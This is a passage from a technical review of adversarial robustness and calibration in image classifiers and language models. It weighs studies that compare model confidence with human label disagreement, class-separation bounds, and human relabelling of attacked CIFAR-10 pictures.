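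Their remedy treats CLIP's output as a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible label probabilities. It has one positive number per class. The proportions between the numbers give the predicted probabilities, and their total measures how much evidence the model has. For two classes, the pairs (55, 45) and (5.5, 4.5) both predict 55%, but the first expresses much more evidence. The uncertainty from lack of evidence is

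C / (total + C)

where C is the number of classes. It is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.17 for the second.

The training loss has two parts. One rewards the correct label on attacked pictures, as in ordinary adversarial training, and the other penalises divergence between the Dirichlet distributions for the attacked and original pictures. The loss therefore penalises small shifts in probability lightly and large jumps heavily, which roughly fits the calibration argument, at least for changes to the picture as small as these.

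| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Correct label only | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| Label and matching probabilities | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| Label and matching Dirichlet distributions | 54.2% | 30.6% |

These are averages over the 16 datasets at 1/255. When the method matched the amount of evidence as well as the probabilities, it recovered about half the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training and slightly improved robustness. In a harder test at 2/255, it had the highest robust accuracy and a lower ECE under attack than the rival methods. Lu and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the robust accuracies may be somewhat too high. Even so, calibration under attack improved without a loss of robustness.

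Methods that only lower confidence can overshoot. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, look for small changes that keep the answer correct but make the network as unsure as possible. Obadinma (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, likewise distorts confidence without changing the label. The inverse attack minimises

cross-entropy with the true label + λ × cross-entropy with a uniform distribution

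With ten classes and λ = 5, the minimum is at 25% for the true class and 8.3% for each of the others. Changes of at most 0.03 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, made a ResNet-18 underconfident by 69 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Most of those images are clear, so the network's probabilities can be far too sensitive even when its predicted class doesn't change, which robust accuracy would not detect.

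Inverse adversarial training adds such pictures to the training data with their correct labels. Cheng and colleagues report that combining it with ordinary adversarial training gave about the same robustness to PGD as adversarial training alone, and better calibration under the inverse attack for changes below 0.08. Two networks trained to be less confident on attacked pictures were especially easy to push into underconfidence. The evidence is weak because the manuscript is unfinished. Two of its results tables are empty, and an instruction to a co-author is still in the text.

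### Fragile and ambiguous, or fragile and clear

None of these experiments sorts easily attacked pictures by whether people find them ambiguous. Qin and colleagues measured margins but used no human votes. Lu and colleagues call one of their measures ambiguity, but they compute it from the model's output, which an attack can distort. Peterson and colleagues had both human votes and attack results for the same 10,000 pictures but reported the attack results only as averages over the whole set.

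Combining the first and last of these studies would be straightforward, because CIFAR-10H covers the CIFAR-10 test set. The most fragile tenth contains 1,000 pictures, and annotators disagreed most on 886, so the two groups could overlap heavily or hardly at all. One could split the fragile tenth by how much annotators disagreed, then compare the network's probabilities with the annotators' votes in each part. If the network were overconfident only on the clear pictures, the calibration argument could still hold for the ambiguous ones, which are the only ones it was meant to explain. If the network were overconfident on both, good calibration could not explain its fragility on the ambiguous pictures either.

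## Do models waver where people do?

If low robustness on ambiguous inputs reflects good calibration, a model should be least sure, and have its decision boundary, where people are most evenly divided. Researchers can test this without attacking the model by comparing its confidence with human votes. The votes are too imprecise to settle close cases, but they should be enough to reveal a large mismatch. Such a mismatch would make accurate uncertainty a poor explanation for the model's fragility.

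### Mistakes and divided votes

The CIFAR-10H votes make it possible to check whether networks go wrong on the pictures that divide people. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Xiao Zhang and David Evans give each picture a label uncertainty score:

score = 1 − share of votes for the recorded label + largest share for any other label

The score is 0 if everyone chose the recorded label and 1 if another label was equally popular. The blurred cat, with 55% of votes for "cat" and 45% for "dog", scores 0.90. A picture scores 2, the maximum, if everyone chose the same wrong label according to the record, so the highest scores suggest labelling mistakes rather than ambiguity.

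Zhang and Evans found that pictures mislabelled by leading robust networks had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, depending on the network, compared with under 0.1 for the whole test set. The networks therefore err more often on pictures that people disagree about. The more accurate networks had higher averages, which suggests that errors on these pictures are among the last to disappear.

Errors can have a higher average score even when most of them are on clear pictures. Suppose every ambiguous picture scores 0.90 and every clear one 0.05. If the errors average 0.20, only 18% of them are on ambiguous pictures. Even without that assumption, the reported averages imply that at most 46% of the errors have a score of 0.5 or more, because no score is negative. In a two-way split, a score of 0.5 means that a quarter of people reject the recorded label.

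Those errors are on unaltered pictures, so they are less useful for learning about attacks than a test in which Zhang and Evans let a robust network skip the 2% of pictures that scored above 0.7. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. These percentages imply the following approximate counts.

| | All 10,000 pictures | The 200 most divisive |
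|---|---|---|
| Right without an attack | 8,970 | 120 |
| Still right under attack | 5,950 | 30 |
| Right answers lost to the attack | 3,020 | 90 |

The attack overturned about three quarters of the right answers on the divisive pictures, compared with a third overall. This network is therefore more fragile on ambiguous pictures, as the calibration argument predicts. But the divisive pictures account for only about 3% of the answers lost. Including pictures with milder disagreement, those scoring above 0.1, brings the count to fewer than 2,000. If the attack overturned three quarters of the right answers on all of them, they would still account for less than half of the losses.

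A second calculation leads Zhang and Evans to give ambiguity a larger role. An attack succeeds if it can move an input into the region where the network errs. A network that errs on 8% of inputs is therefore most robust when as few other inputs as possible lie within 8/255 of that region. If the region can be anywhere, the estimated limit on robust accuracy is about 90%. If the region must have an average score of at least 0.17, as real networks' errors do, the limit falls to about 82%.

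The best network at the time reached 66%, leaving a 16-point gap to 82% that this allowance for ambiguity doesn't explain. The leaderboard's 2024 leader, at 73.71%, has since closed nearly half of that gap. The 82% may be too low, because the greedy search used to place the error region can miss a position with fewer neighbours.

### Pictures made on a network's boundary

Another approach is to generate images at the networks' boundaries and ask people what they see. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* with about 20,000 artificial handwritten digits. They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, and at each step they adjusted the picture to bring one or two classifiers closer to a chosen response.

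In one version, a single classifier had to give each of two digits, such as 3 and 7, a probability above 0.4. In the other, one classifier had to label the picture a 3 and a second one had to label it a 7, both with more than 90% confidence. A picture of the second kind lies between the two classifiers' boundaries and may not be close to either.

People then said which digit they saw, with no time limit. After excluding participants who failed the attention checks, Wei and colleagues had 116,715 answers from 246 people, or about six answers per picture. For close to 80% of the pictures, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

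That is weaker evidence of a shared boundary than it may seem, because nearly everyone chose the same digit for about half of the pictures (those with an entropy near zero). If the true odds for a picture were 55 to 45, six people would all agree only about 4% of the time, so most of the pictures in that half can't have had odds that close.

The result also depended on the pair of digits. When the pair was 1 and 7 or 4 and 9, more than 35% of the pictures divided people between the two digits. When it was 7 and 8, fewer than 3% did, even though the classifiers have a boundary between those digits too.

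Wei and colleagues also compared how uncertain networks and people were about each picture. For a small VGG network trained on ordinary MNIST labels, the rank correlation between its entropy and people's was only 0.08. After they fine-tuned it on people's answers, the correlation on held-out pictures was 0.74. The 0.08 may understate how well such a network matches people on ordinary digits, because Wei and colleagues had selected the pictures for the classifiers' responses, which limits how much the entropy can vary. But the improvement is large and suggests that the network could represent human disagreement but had not learned it from single labels.

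Some of that disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Fine-tuning a separate network on each participant's answers improved predictions of that person's choices for 241 of the 246 participants. So a 55 to 45 vote doesn't have to mean that each person was unsure, because some people may reliably see a 3 where others reliably see a 5.

The diffusion model kept the pictures looking like handwriting. Without it, people could not recognise the pictures and answered almost at random. Because the model generates new digits instead of slightly altering real ones, the pictures are not ordinary adversarial examples. They show where the classifiers' boundaries lie among plausible digits, but not how far any real digit is from a boundary.

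In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method for facial expressions. They collected 22,450 answers from 66 people about 1,678 generated faces, each shown for a fifth of a second. For nearly 80% of the faces, more than 60% of the answers went to the two intended emotions, and people disagreed at least a little about the vast majority of faces. But people also disagree about the expressions on ordinary faces, so these figures alone don't show that human disagreement is greatest at the classifier's boundary.

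Pavlovic and colleagues compared human and model uncertainty on digits that had not been selected for lying on a boundary. Their 480 annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible labels. The researchers correlated the share of annotators who were unsure about a picture with the probability a network assigned to the correct label late in training. A negative correlation means the network was less confident in the correct label where more people were unsure.

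On MNIST, the correlation was between −0.62 and −0.71 for three small networks trained on people's answers, and between −0.34 and −0.47 for the same networks trained on majority labels. These correlations were measured on the training images, so the first group's training labels already included how much people disagreed. The second group is more informative because its labels did not record disagreement, yet its confidence was still somewhat lower where people were unsure.

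The amounts of uncertainty were much less accurate. On test digits that people disagreed about, the KL divergence between the votes and the predictions of LeNet, an early convolutional network, was 1.66 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on people's answers. On test digits with unanimous votes, it was about 0.18 either way. A network trained on majority labels can therefore learn roughly which digits are doubtful and still be far too confident on them. Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately used simple networks and a simple task, so results may differ for larger networks and for photographs.

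### Changes made to fool networks

If altering a photograph of a cat made "dog" more probable, people should answer "dog" more often too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people with changes of 32 steps out of 255 per colour value. They computed the changes using ten ordinary networks, each with an added layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast noise, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

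As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The upside-down pattern altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the original fooled them on 57% to 89%. People made more mistakes with the original pattern than with the upside-down one. For what appears to be the same experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues report that the original pattern raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points, or about two thirds of a standard deviation, compared with the upside-down one.

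To test whether errors rose only because the changes hid useful detail, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which both available answers were wrong. For example, they altered an airplane to resemble a dog and asked whether it was a cat or a dog. These changes were slightly larger, at 40 steps. For all three pairs of categories, people chose the category that the change was meant to suggest more often than chance, so the changes carried some information about the category that people could use. But with unlimited time, people generally still gave the original label, so a changed answer from a network remains a mistake.

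The side-by-side task of Veerabadran and colleagues, which used much smaller changes and had no time limit, also allows a direct comparison between people and a network. When the change was 2 steps out of 255, people followed it on 52% of trials in one experiment, while a network not used to design it followed it on 85.3%. In log-odds, the human preference is 0.08 and the network's is 1.76, about 22 times as large. Inattention can explain little of this gap. If a tenth of the human answers were random, correcting for them would raise the human figure only to 52.2%.

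The networks were somewhat better at predicting which pictures would sway people. In three experiments, the rank correlation between human bias and a network's bias across pictures was between 0.13 and 0.29. The correlation is positive, so people and networks respond to some of the same features, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

All of this changes when an adversarially trained network generates the alterations. The last two rows of the table show Gaziv and colleagues' results on the same task, with the same limit on the size of the change.

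| Source of the changes | Largest change | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary networks | 32/255 per value | 63 or 71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors |
| Group of networks, pictures side by side | 2/255 to 16/255 per value | Unlimited | Choices 3 to 7 points from chance |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | L2 length of 30 | 200 ms | Almost none |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | L2 length of 30 | 200 ms | About 90% of answers leave the original category |

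An L2 length of 30 is well below the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet pictures, and random changes of that length do not change people's answers. Changes of the same length do affect people when their direction comes from the adversarially trained network. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. When Gaziv and colleagues altered a picture toward two categories at once, people's answers often split between the two, though not perfectly. Inputs that are ambiguous to such a network can therefore be ambiguous to people too.

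The usual attack limits are too small for these effects to matter much. By Gaziv and colleagues' measure, image changes made with their most effective network needed an L2 length of about 9 to have a 10% effect in steering people towards a chosen category. A change within the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value has an L2 length of at most 6.1.

Networks adversarially trained against changes of length 3 were the most efficient at steering people, followed by those trained at 10, while those trained at 1 were much less effective. So even among adversarially trained networks, agreement with people depends on the size of the changes used in training.

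### Where robust networks and people part ways

A network can respond to some of the same changes as people and still put its category boundaries in different places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such differences by comparing four robust ImageNet networks in pairs. For each pair, they searched the inputs of an image generator for images that the two networks confidently put in different categories, such as lion and garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for 1,008 of these images, with no time limit and ten answers per image.

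The majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each of the four networks matched it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the two being compared always gave opposite answers. Exactly one of them matched each person, so the average over all four had to be about 50%. The result does show that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others.

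The stronger evidence is that people mostly agreed about the pictures, so by their standard at least one network in each pair was often confidently wrong. If the pictures had been ambiguous, the networks' disagreement might have been excusable, but their confidence would not have been. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

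When the analysis took into account how strongly the networks preferred an answer and how sure people felt, two of the four original networks showed a weak positive match with people and the other two did not. The experiment was designed to find disagreements, so it can't show how common they are among ordinary photographs. Its pictures, like Wei and colleagues' digits, are also newly generated, not small alterations of real ones. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone inferring from a network's robustness that its remaining fragile inputs are ambiguous to people.

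Networks are also confident about some images that leave people unsure. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people patterns that look meaningless but that a network assigns to a category with high confidence. In one experiment, participants guessed the network's answer from 48 labels, and about 90% of them did better than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people matched the network on only about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance. Two matches out of 48 were enough for a participant to count as better than chance.

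They then gave people four plausible labels for each of ten such pictures. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives included a lighter and a table lamp. People's agreement with the network fell to 28.5% (chance was 25%), although the network was more than 99% confident about every picture. People used colour and shape to narrow down the options, but these fitted several categories about equally well. A model that matched their uncertainty would have spread its probability over those categories.

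### Wording and disagreement in language models

For text, the equivalent of a small change to an image is a rewording that keeps the meaning. Rewording a question this way doesn't change people's considered answers, so the label distribution stays the same. A language model with accurate probabilities should therefore give the same probabilities for every wording. If those probabilities are close to even, a tiny error can still change which answer is more likely, and a model that samples its answers from its probabilities will vary even when the wording stays the same. Counting changed answers is therefore not enough to distinguish accurate uncertainty from sensitivity to wording.

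Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, developed measures that separate the two. Their MoralChoice survey has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly preferable, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither is, such as whether to tell a white lie. They put each scenario to 28 language models in six forms, combining three ways of asking with two orders of the options. They sampled several answers to each form to estimate the model's probabilities, then computed

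consistency = 1 − average of KL(probabilities for one form ‖ average probabilities over all forms)

They also averaged the entropy of the answers within each form. Their consistency score is 1 minus Smith and Gal's mutual information, computed across wordings instead of versions of a network. A model that gives an action 55% in all six forms has a consistency of 1 and an average entropy of 0.69. One that gives 99% in three forms and 11% in the other three has a consistency of 0.51 and an average entropy of 0.20. If people split 55 to 45, the first model is exactly right, while the second is nearly certain of opposite answers depending on the wording.

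Most of the models gave commonsense answers in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, which broadly supports the calibration view. But some were uncertain even in clear scenarios, partly because their answers depended on the wording, and that uncertainty doesn't reflect human disagreement. Others had firm preferences in ambiguous scenarios, and Scherrer and colleagues found especially strong agreement among several commercial models, including GPT-4 and an early version of Claude.

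A firm preference on a moral question is harder to call an error than false certainty about a blurred picture. If people disagree about assisted suicide, a model that consistently takes one side may be giving its own answer instead of predicting theirs. The calibration argument applies only if the model's probabilities are supposed to represent what people would say.

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) tested later models on the same survey and examined the effect of wording more directly. When the researchers changed the type of question but kept the scenario, most models gave matching answers in the clear scenarios, but consistency was markedly lower in the ambiguous ones, where the right choice was less obvious.

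The calibration view predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish that the probabilities were accurate. If a model draws its answer at random from stable odds of 55 to 45, two answers agree only 50.5% of the time, compared with 98% at odds of 99 to 1. Agreement would also be low if rewording an ambiguous question switched a model from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in another. Distinguishing these cases requires the probabilities for each wording, which Scherrer and colleagues' consistency measure uses.

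Models can be compared more closely with people on language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, because some datasets have many human judgments for each pair of sentences. *Distributed NLI* (2021) examined the pairs on which models' predictions were furthest from the distribution of human answers. The basic model tended to be overconfident on substantially ambiguous pairs, whose meaning often depended on missing context. Recalibration and methods that average over several versions of a model only partly reduced the overconfidence. Most of the basic model's ten worst pairs remained among the ten worst after these corrections, so the models had failed to identify which pairs were ambiguous.

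Newer training methods can make such overconfidence hard to avoid. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a request is safe. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the right answer, with reinforcement learning, which has the model reason first and rewards it if its final answer is right. The table gives their results for the largest model, in percent.

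| Training | Commonsense accuracy | Commonsense ECE | Safety accuracy | Safety ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.5 | 16.8 | 81.8 | 17.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3 | 6.0 | 88.1 | 3.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8 | 14.8 | 88.8 | 10.7 |

A model that assigned 100% probability to every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate. After reinforcement learning, the actual model's error rate on the commonsense questions was 16.2% and its ECE was 14.8%, close to the most that overconfidence could produce at that error rate. It assigned nearly all its answers a probability close to 1, so its confidence could not distinguish contested questions from easy ones.

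Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning the model writes first, which settles the answer, so the last step only copies it. The model's real uncertainty may instead appear as different conclusions when it reasons through the question again, which the probability of the final word in a single run can't measure. Their tests measure whether answers are correct, not whether people disagree about them. They therefore show that this probability is a poor guide to the model's uncertainty, but not how models treat ambiguous questions.

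Asking a model to state its confidence in words has a different weakness, because the answer can depend on the instructions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had AI agents estimate whether programming work had succeeded. Telling them to search for bugs first reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. The agents also took nearly twice as many steps, so part of the change may come from the extra checking. The Claude model became better at separating successes from failures, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. The GPT model's AUROC stayed at about 0.55, barely above chance, so it had probably become more cautious about successes and failures alike.

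## Do the classes meet within the attacker's reach?

If no change of up to 8/255 can turn a probable cat into a probable dog, every correct answer that an attack of that size overturns is the model's error, however hard the picture was to classify. If some changes can, part of the lost accuracy is unavoidable, like the 30.9% error in the example with two overlapping normal distributions. Which case applies to photographs depends on how close together the classes lie. Researchers have tried to measure this distance in several ways, and their results conflict.

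### Distances between labelled pictures

The most direct method is to measure the distance between pictures with different labels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. An attacker who can move each input by less than r then cannot make a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog identical.

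For each of four standard image sets, the table gives the smallest L-infinity distance between two training pictures with different labels, and the smallest between a test picture and a training picture with different labels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column divides the smaller of these two distances by the usual attack radius, and a ratio above 2 means that the sampled classes are separated at that radius. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses only some of the ImageNet classes.

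| Data | Test to training | Training to training | Usual radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels differ by 54 steps out of 255 in at least one colour value. The sampled classes are therefore r-separated for r up to 27 steps, more than three times the usual attack limit of 8.

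Yang and colleagues then prove that whenever classes are r-separated, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the input. An image of a cat is at distance zero from the class of cats and at least 2r from every other class. Changing the image by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the class of cats is still less than r away, every other class is still more than r away, and the classifier still picks "cat".

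If the four image sets are typical of their classes, every failure at the usual radii is avoidable. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict, and they attribute the failures of real networks to training. The three most robust methods they tested did much better on training pictures than on test pictures, with and without an attack. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for two of them.

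The theorem, however, is of little use for ambiguous inputs, because in an r-separated problem every input belongs to exactly one class. A blurred picture that shows a cat 55% of the time and a dog 45% of the time belongs to both classes, so the distance between them is zero at that picture. Such overlap can't be seen in CIFAR-10, which records only one label for each picture. SVHN contains one picture that appears twice with different labels, but Yang and colleagues excluded it, along with a very noisy example, before computing the distance in the table.

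Large distances between samples are also weak evidence that the classes are far apart. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides its label. Two such numbers lie within 0.2 of each other with probability 0.36, so the chance that two pictures are this close in every number is 0.36 to the power of 3,072, or about 1 in 10¹³⁶³. Any sample anyone could collect would look r-separated for r = 0.1, even though both labels are equally likely for every picture and no classifier can beat guessing. Real photographs are much more alike, but the same problem applies. Unless pictures of the same class are often within 8 steps of each other, the sample is too sparse to show what lies within 8 steps of a picture of a cat.

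Yang and colleagues accept part of this. Their theorem covers all the pictures that could occur, but they measured only the ones in the data. They reply that any close pairs must be rare enough not to turn up in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those sets should still be possible. That is reasonable if the only threat is a real dog photograph that nearly matches a cat photograph. But an attacker computes new pictures, and the distances between existing pictures don't show how people would label the new ones.

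Zhang and Sun object that taking and compressing a photograph always loses information, so some uncertainty about the label is inevitable. They cite CIFAR-10H, where annotators disagreed about more than a third of the pictures. Some of that disagreement is due to careless clicking, and a stricter count, which includes only the pictures that divided annotators most, comes to under 9%. But if even a few per cent of the pictures are truly ambiguous, the classes of CIFAR-10 are not r-separated for any r.

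### A ceiling from blurred classes

Zhang and Sun therefore assume the opposite, that the classes overlap, and try to calculate how much robustness the overlap allows. This requires the probability density of each class, which nobody knows for photographs, so they estimate it from the sampled pictures. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small hump of probability on each sample and adds up the humps.

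Next they spread each class's density evenly over the attacker's radius. If p_k(x) is the density of class k and v is a uniform density over all changes of size at most ε, the blurred density is

q_k(x) = ∫ p_k(x − δ) v(δ) dδ

They find the most probable class at every point of the blurred distribution and draw a boundary where that class changes. They then count two kinds of unavoidable failure. Every input within ε of the boundary fails, because an attacker can push it across. Every input further away fails with the probability that its label differs from the most probable class at that point. The ceiling on robust accuracy is 100% minus the combined rate of these failures.

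For CIFAR-10 this gives a ceiling of 67.49% at a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. Zhang and Sun find that the ceiling falls as the radius grows. They compare it with certified robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network provably labels correctly under every change within the radius. By their account, the best certified result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, still below the ceiling.

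Networks tested by attack have exceeded the ceiling. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network that leads the RobustBench leaderboard, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. This does not formally refute the ceiling, because attacks can overestimate robustness, as Zhang and Sun note.

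But the overestimate would have to be at least 6.22 percentage points. If the ceiling is right, changes of at most 2/255 defeat this network on at least 32.51% of the test pictures. AutoAttack was allowed changes four times as large and defeated it on 26.29%, so it must have missed at least 622 pictures on which a change of 2/255 or less would have succeeded. The RobustBench records make that unlikely. Stronger evaluations of ordinary networks have lowered the score by less than 0.2 percentage points. The score fell by more than two points only for models with unusual components that interfere with standard attacks.

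So the ceiling is almost certainly too low, and two parts of the method are likely reasons. One is the density estimate, because 50,000 pictures are extremely sparse in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the width of the humps largely determines how much the estimated classes overlap.

The other reason is that the formula gives only an approximate limit. This can be checked on the two normal distributions, where the exact answer is known. At a radius of 0.5, blurring raises the standard deviation of each class from 1 to 1.04. The boundary stays at zero, and the two kinds of failure add up to 31.5%. The formula therefore gives a ceiling of 68.5%, but the Bayes-optimal classifier achieves 69.1%. The discrepancy is small here, and it arises because the formula counts failures among blurred inputs, which are more spread out than the real ones.

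The calculation still helps separate two sources of error. Zhang and Sun put the unavoidable error on unaltered pictures at no more than 5.2% for both CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. Most of the 32.51% therefore comes from requiring each label to hold across a whole neighbourhood, rather than from pictures that were ambiguous from the start.

A follow-up shows how much depends on the attacker's freedom to choose the worst change. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, count a correct answer as robust if at most a share κ of random changes within the radius would alter it. With κ = 10%, the ceiling for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for FashionMNIST at a radius of 0.1 was more than 27% higher than under the strict definition and close to the ceiling on ordinary accuracy. One of their results helps to explain the difference. For an optimal classifier under an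 L-infinity limit, tolerating a share κ of altered answers guarantees complete stability only within the smaller radius

ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

where n is the number of values in the picture. With n = 3,072 and κ = 0.1, the smaller radius is about 0.05% of the original one, or a thousandth of a step. By these estimates, overlap between the classes hardly matters for random noise, and it limits robustness only when someone searches for the most damaging direction.

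### Attacked pictures that people relabel

Both approaches infer from the data what the attacker can reach. Bartoldson and colleagues instead looked at what an attack had produced. They began by asking why robust accuracy on such a simple image set had stalled, and first tested whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem.

They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted the loss to a curve. For perfect artificial pictures it has the form

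loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms vanish as N and D grow, and E remains. They estimated E at 0.48, which by their conversion from loss to accuracy corresponds to about 90%. A second form of the curve put E at 0.52, which corresponds to about 87%. Even the first plateau would be far out of reach, since matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed.

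A plateau below 100% may come from the network and training method rather than the pictures. E includes everything that this type of network and this training method cannot learn at any size, and another method might have a lower E. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore asked three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, to label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. The people chose one of the ten classes for each picture, with no mention of a time limit, and marked their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the unaltered versions.

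A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. There were 1,902 valid pictures and 727 invalid ones. Bartoldson and colleagues report that in 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters made the same mistake as the network because the picture clearly seemed to show an object of the wrong class. The rest showed no clear object. The counts below for these two groups are calculated from that percentage.

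| Attacked pictures that the network got wrong | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original label still fits | 1,902 | 72% |
| Looks clearly like another class | about 284 | 11% |
| Shows no clear object | about 443 | 17% |

By the best available estimate, about 28% of the network's failures are excusable, because the original label no longer fits the picture. The other 72% are errors by the network.

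The 11% show that the classes do meet within the attacker's reach, at least for some pictures. In one case, which also appears in the team's public *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, a change within 8/255 turned a picture of a horse into one that people and networks both see as a dog. Distances between samples could not show this. The sampled classes of CIFAR-10 are 54 steps apart, but the nearest picture that people would call a dog is much closer to the horse than the nearest photograph labelled "dog".

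However, these pictures are not ambiguous. A model that calls the altered horse a dog agrees with people, and it can do so with high confidence and still be calibrated. Uncertainty would be the right response only to the 17% without a clear object, where a confident answer would be an error. The figures also don't show how many of these pictures were ambiguous before the attack. People gave the original label about 64% of the time on the attacked pictures. They did better on the unaltered versions but still mislabelled more than a tenth of them, so the attack probably succeeded disproportionately on pictures that were already hard.

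Removing the invalid pictures from the benchmark changes the scores as follows. The human scores are based on the assumption that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked pictures that the network got right.

| | All pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated average | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

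The network's score and the human score both improve by almost six points, so the gap between them stays the same. Invalid pictures explain why nobody should expect 100% on this benchmark, but not why the network does worse than people.

The split between 28% and 72% is approximate. All three people were members of the research team and knew the pictures had been attacked, which could have affected their answers in either direction. The validity rule also accepts many pictures on which people disagree. If each of four raters independently had a 55% chance of saying "cat", at least two would do so 76% of the time, and the picture would count as valid. Many pictures with nearly even odds may therefore be among the 1,902. Counting each person's errors separately, without the rule, gives a somewhat larger share than 28%. On average, people also mislabelled about 36% of the pictures that beat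 the network.

The attack was also aimed at the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their figures don't measure how well people would do if someone attacked them. Some other change within 8/255 might have altered what people saw in the valid group's pictures, or in the pictures that the network got right. Subject to the doubts about the raters, the 727 pictures are therefore evidence that an attacker can remove the original label from at least 7% of the test set. The true share may be higher, but we don't know by how much.

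These proportions may also be specific to small pictures. CIFAR-10 pictures contain little detail, so eight steps can cover much of the difference between a horse and a dog. On larger ImageNet photographs, Gaziv and colleagues needed changes beyond the usual limit to steer people noticeably towards a chosen category. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how common invalid pictures are on other benchmarks.

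More recent results suggest that some of the network's errors are easy to remove. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) kept the leading network's learned features and replaced only its final layer, which normally scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. The new layer picks the class whose typical example is closest to the input's features. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 74.1% to 76.4% under the same set of attacks, but ordinary accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

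The comparison needs care because the new layer also depends on the old layer's hard decisions, which gives a standard attack misleading gradients. Wang therefore attacked smoother substitutes, tried the resulting pictures on the real model, and added an attack that needs no gradients. Without such precautions, a test can overstate robustness. An earlier modification of the same network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10% after an attack adapted to its design. The gain from the new layer is modest, but if a different final layer can correct these answers from the same features, neither the ambiguity of the pictures nor a true change of class made the failures unavoidable.

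### Models that are too stable

If a change within the radius can turn a horse into a dog, a model can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct one has changed. This is excessive stability. Robust accuracy counts it as a success because the benchmark label is still "horse".

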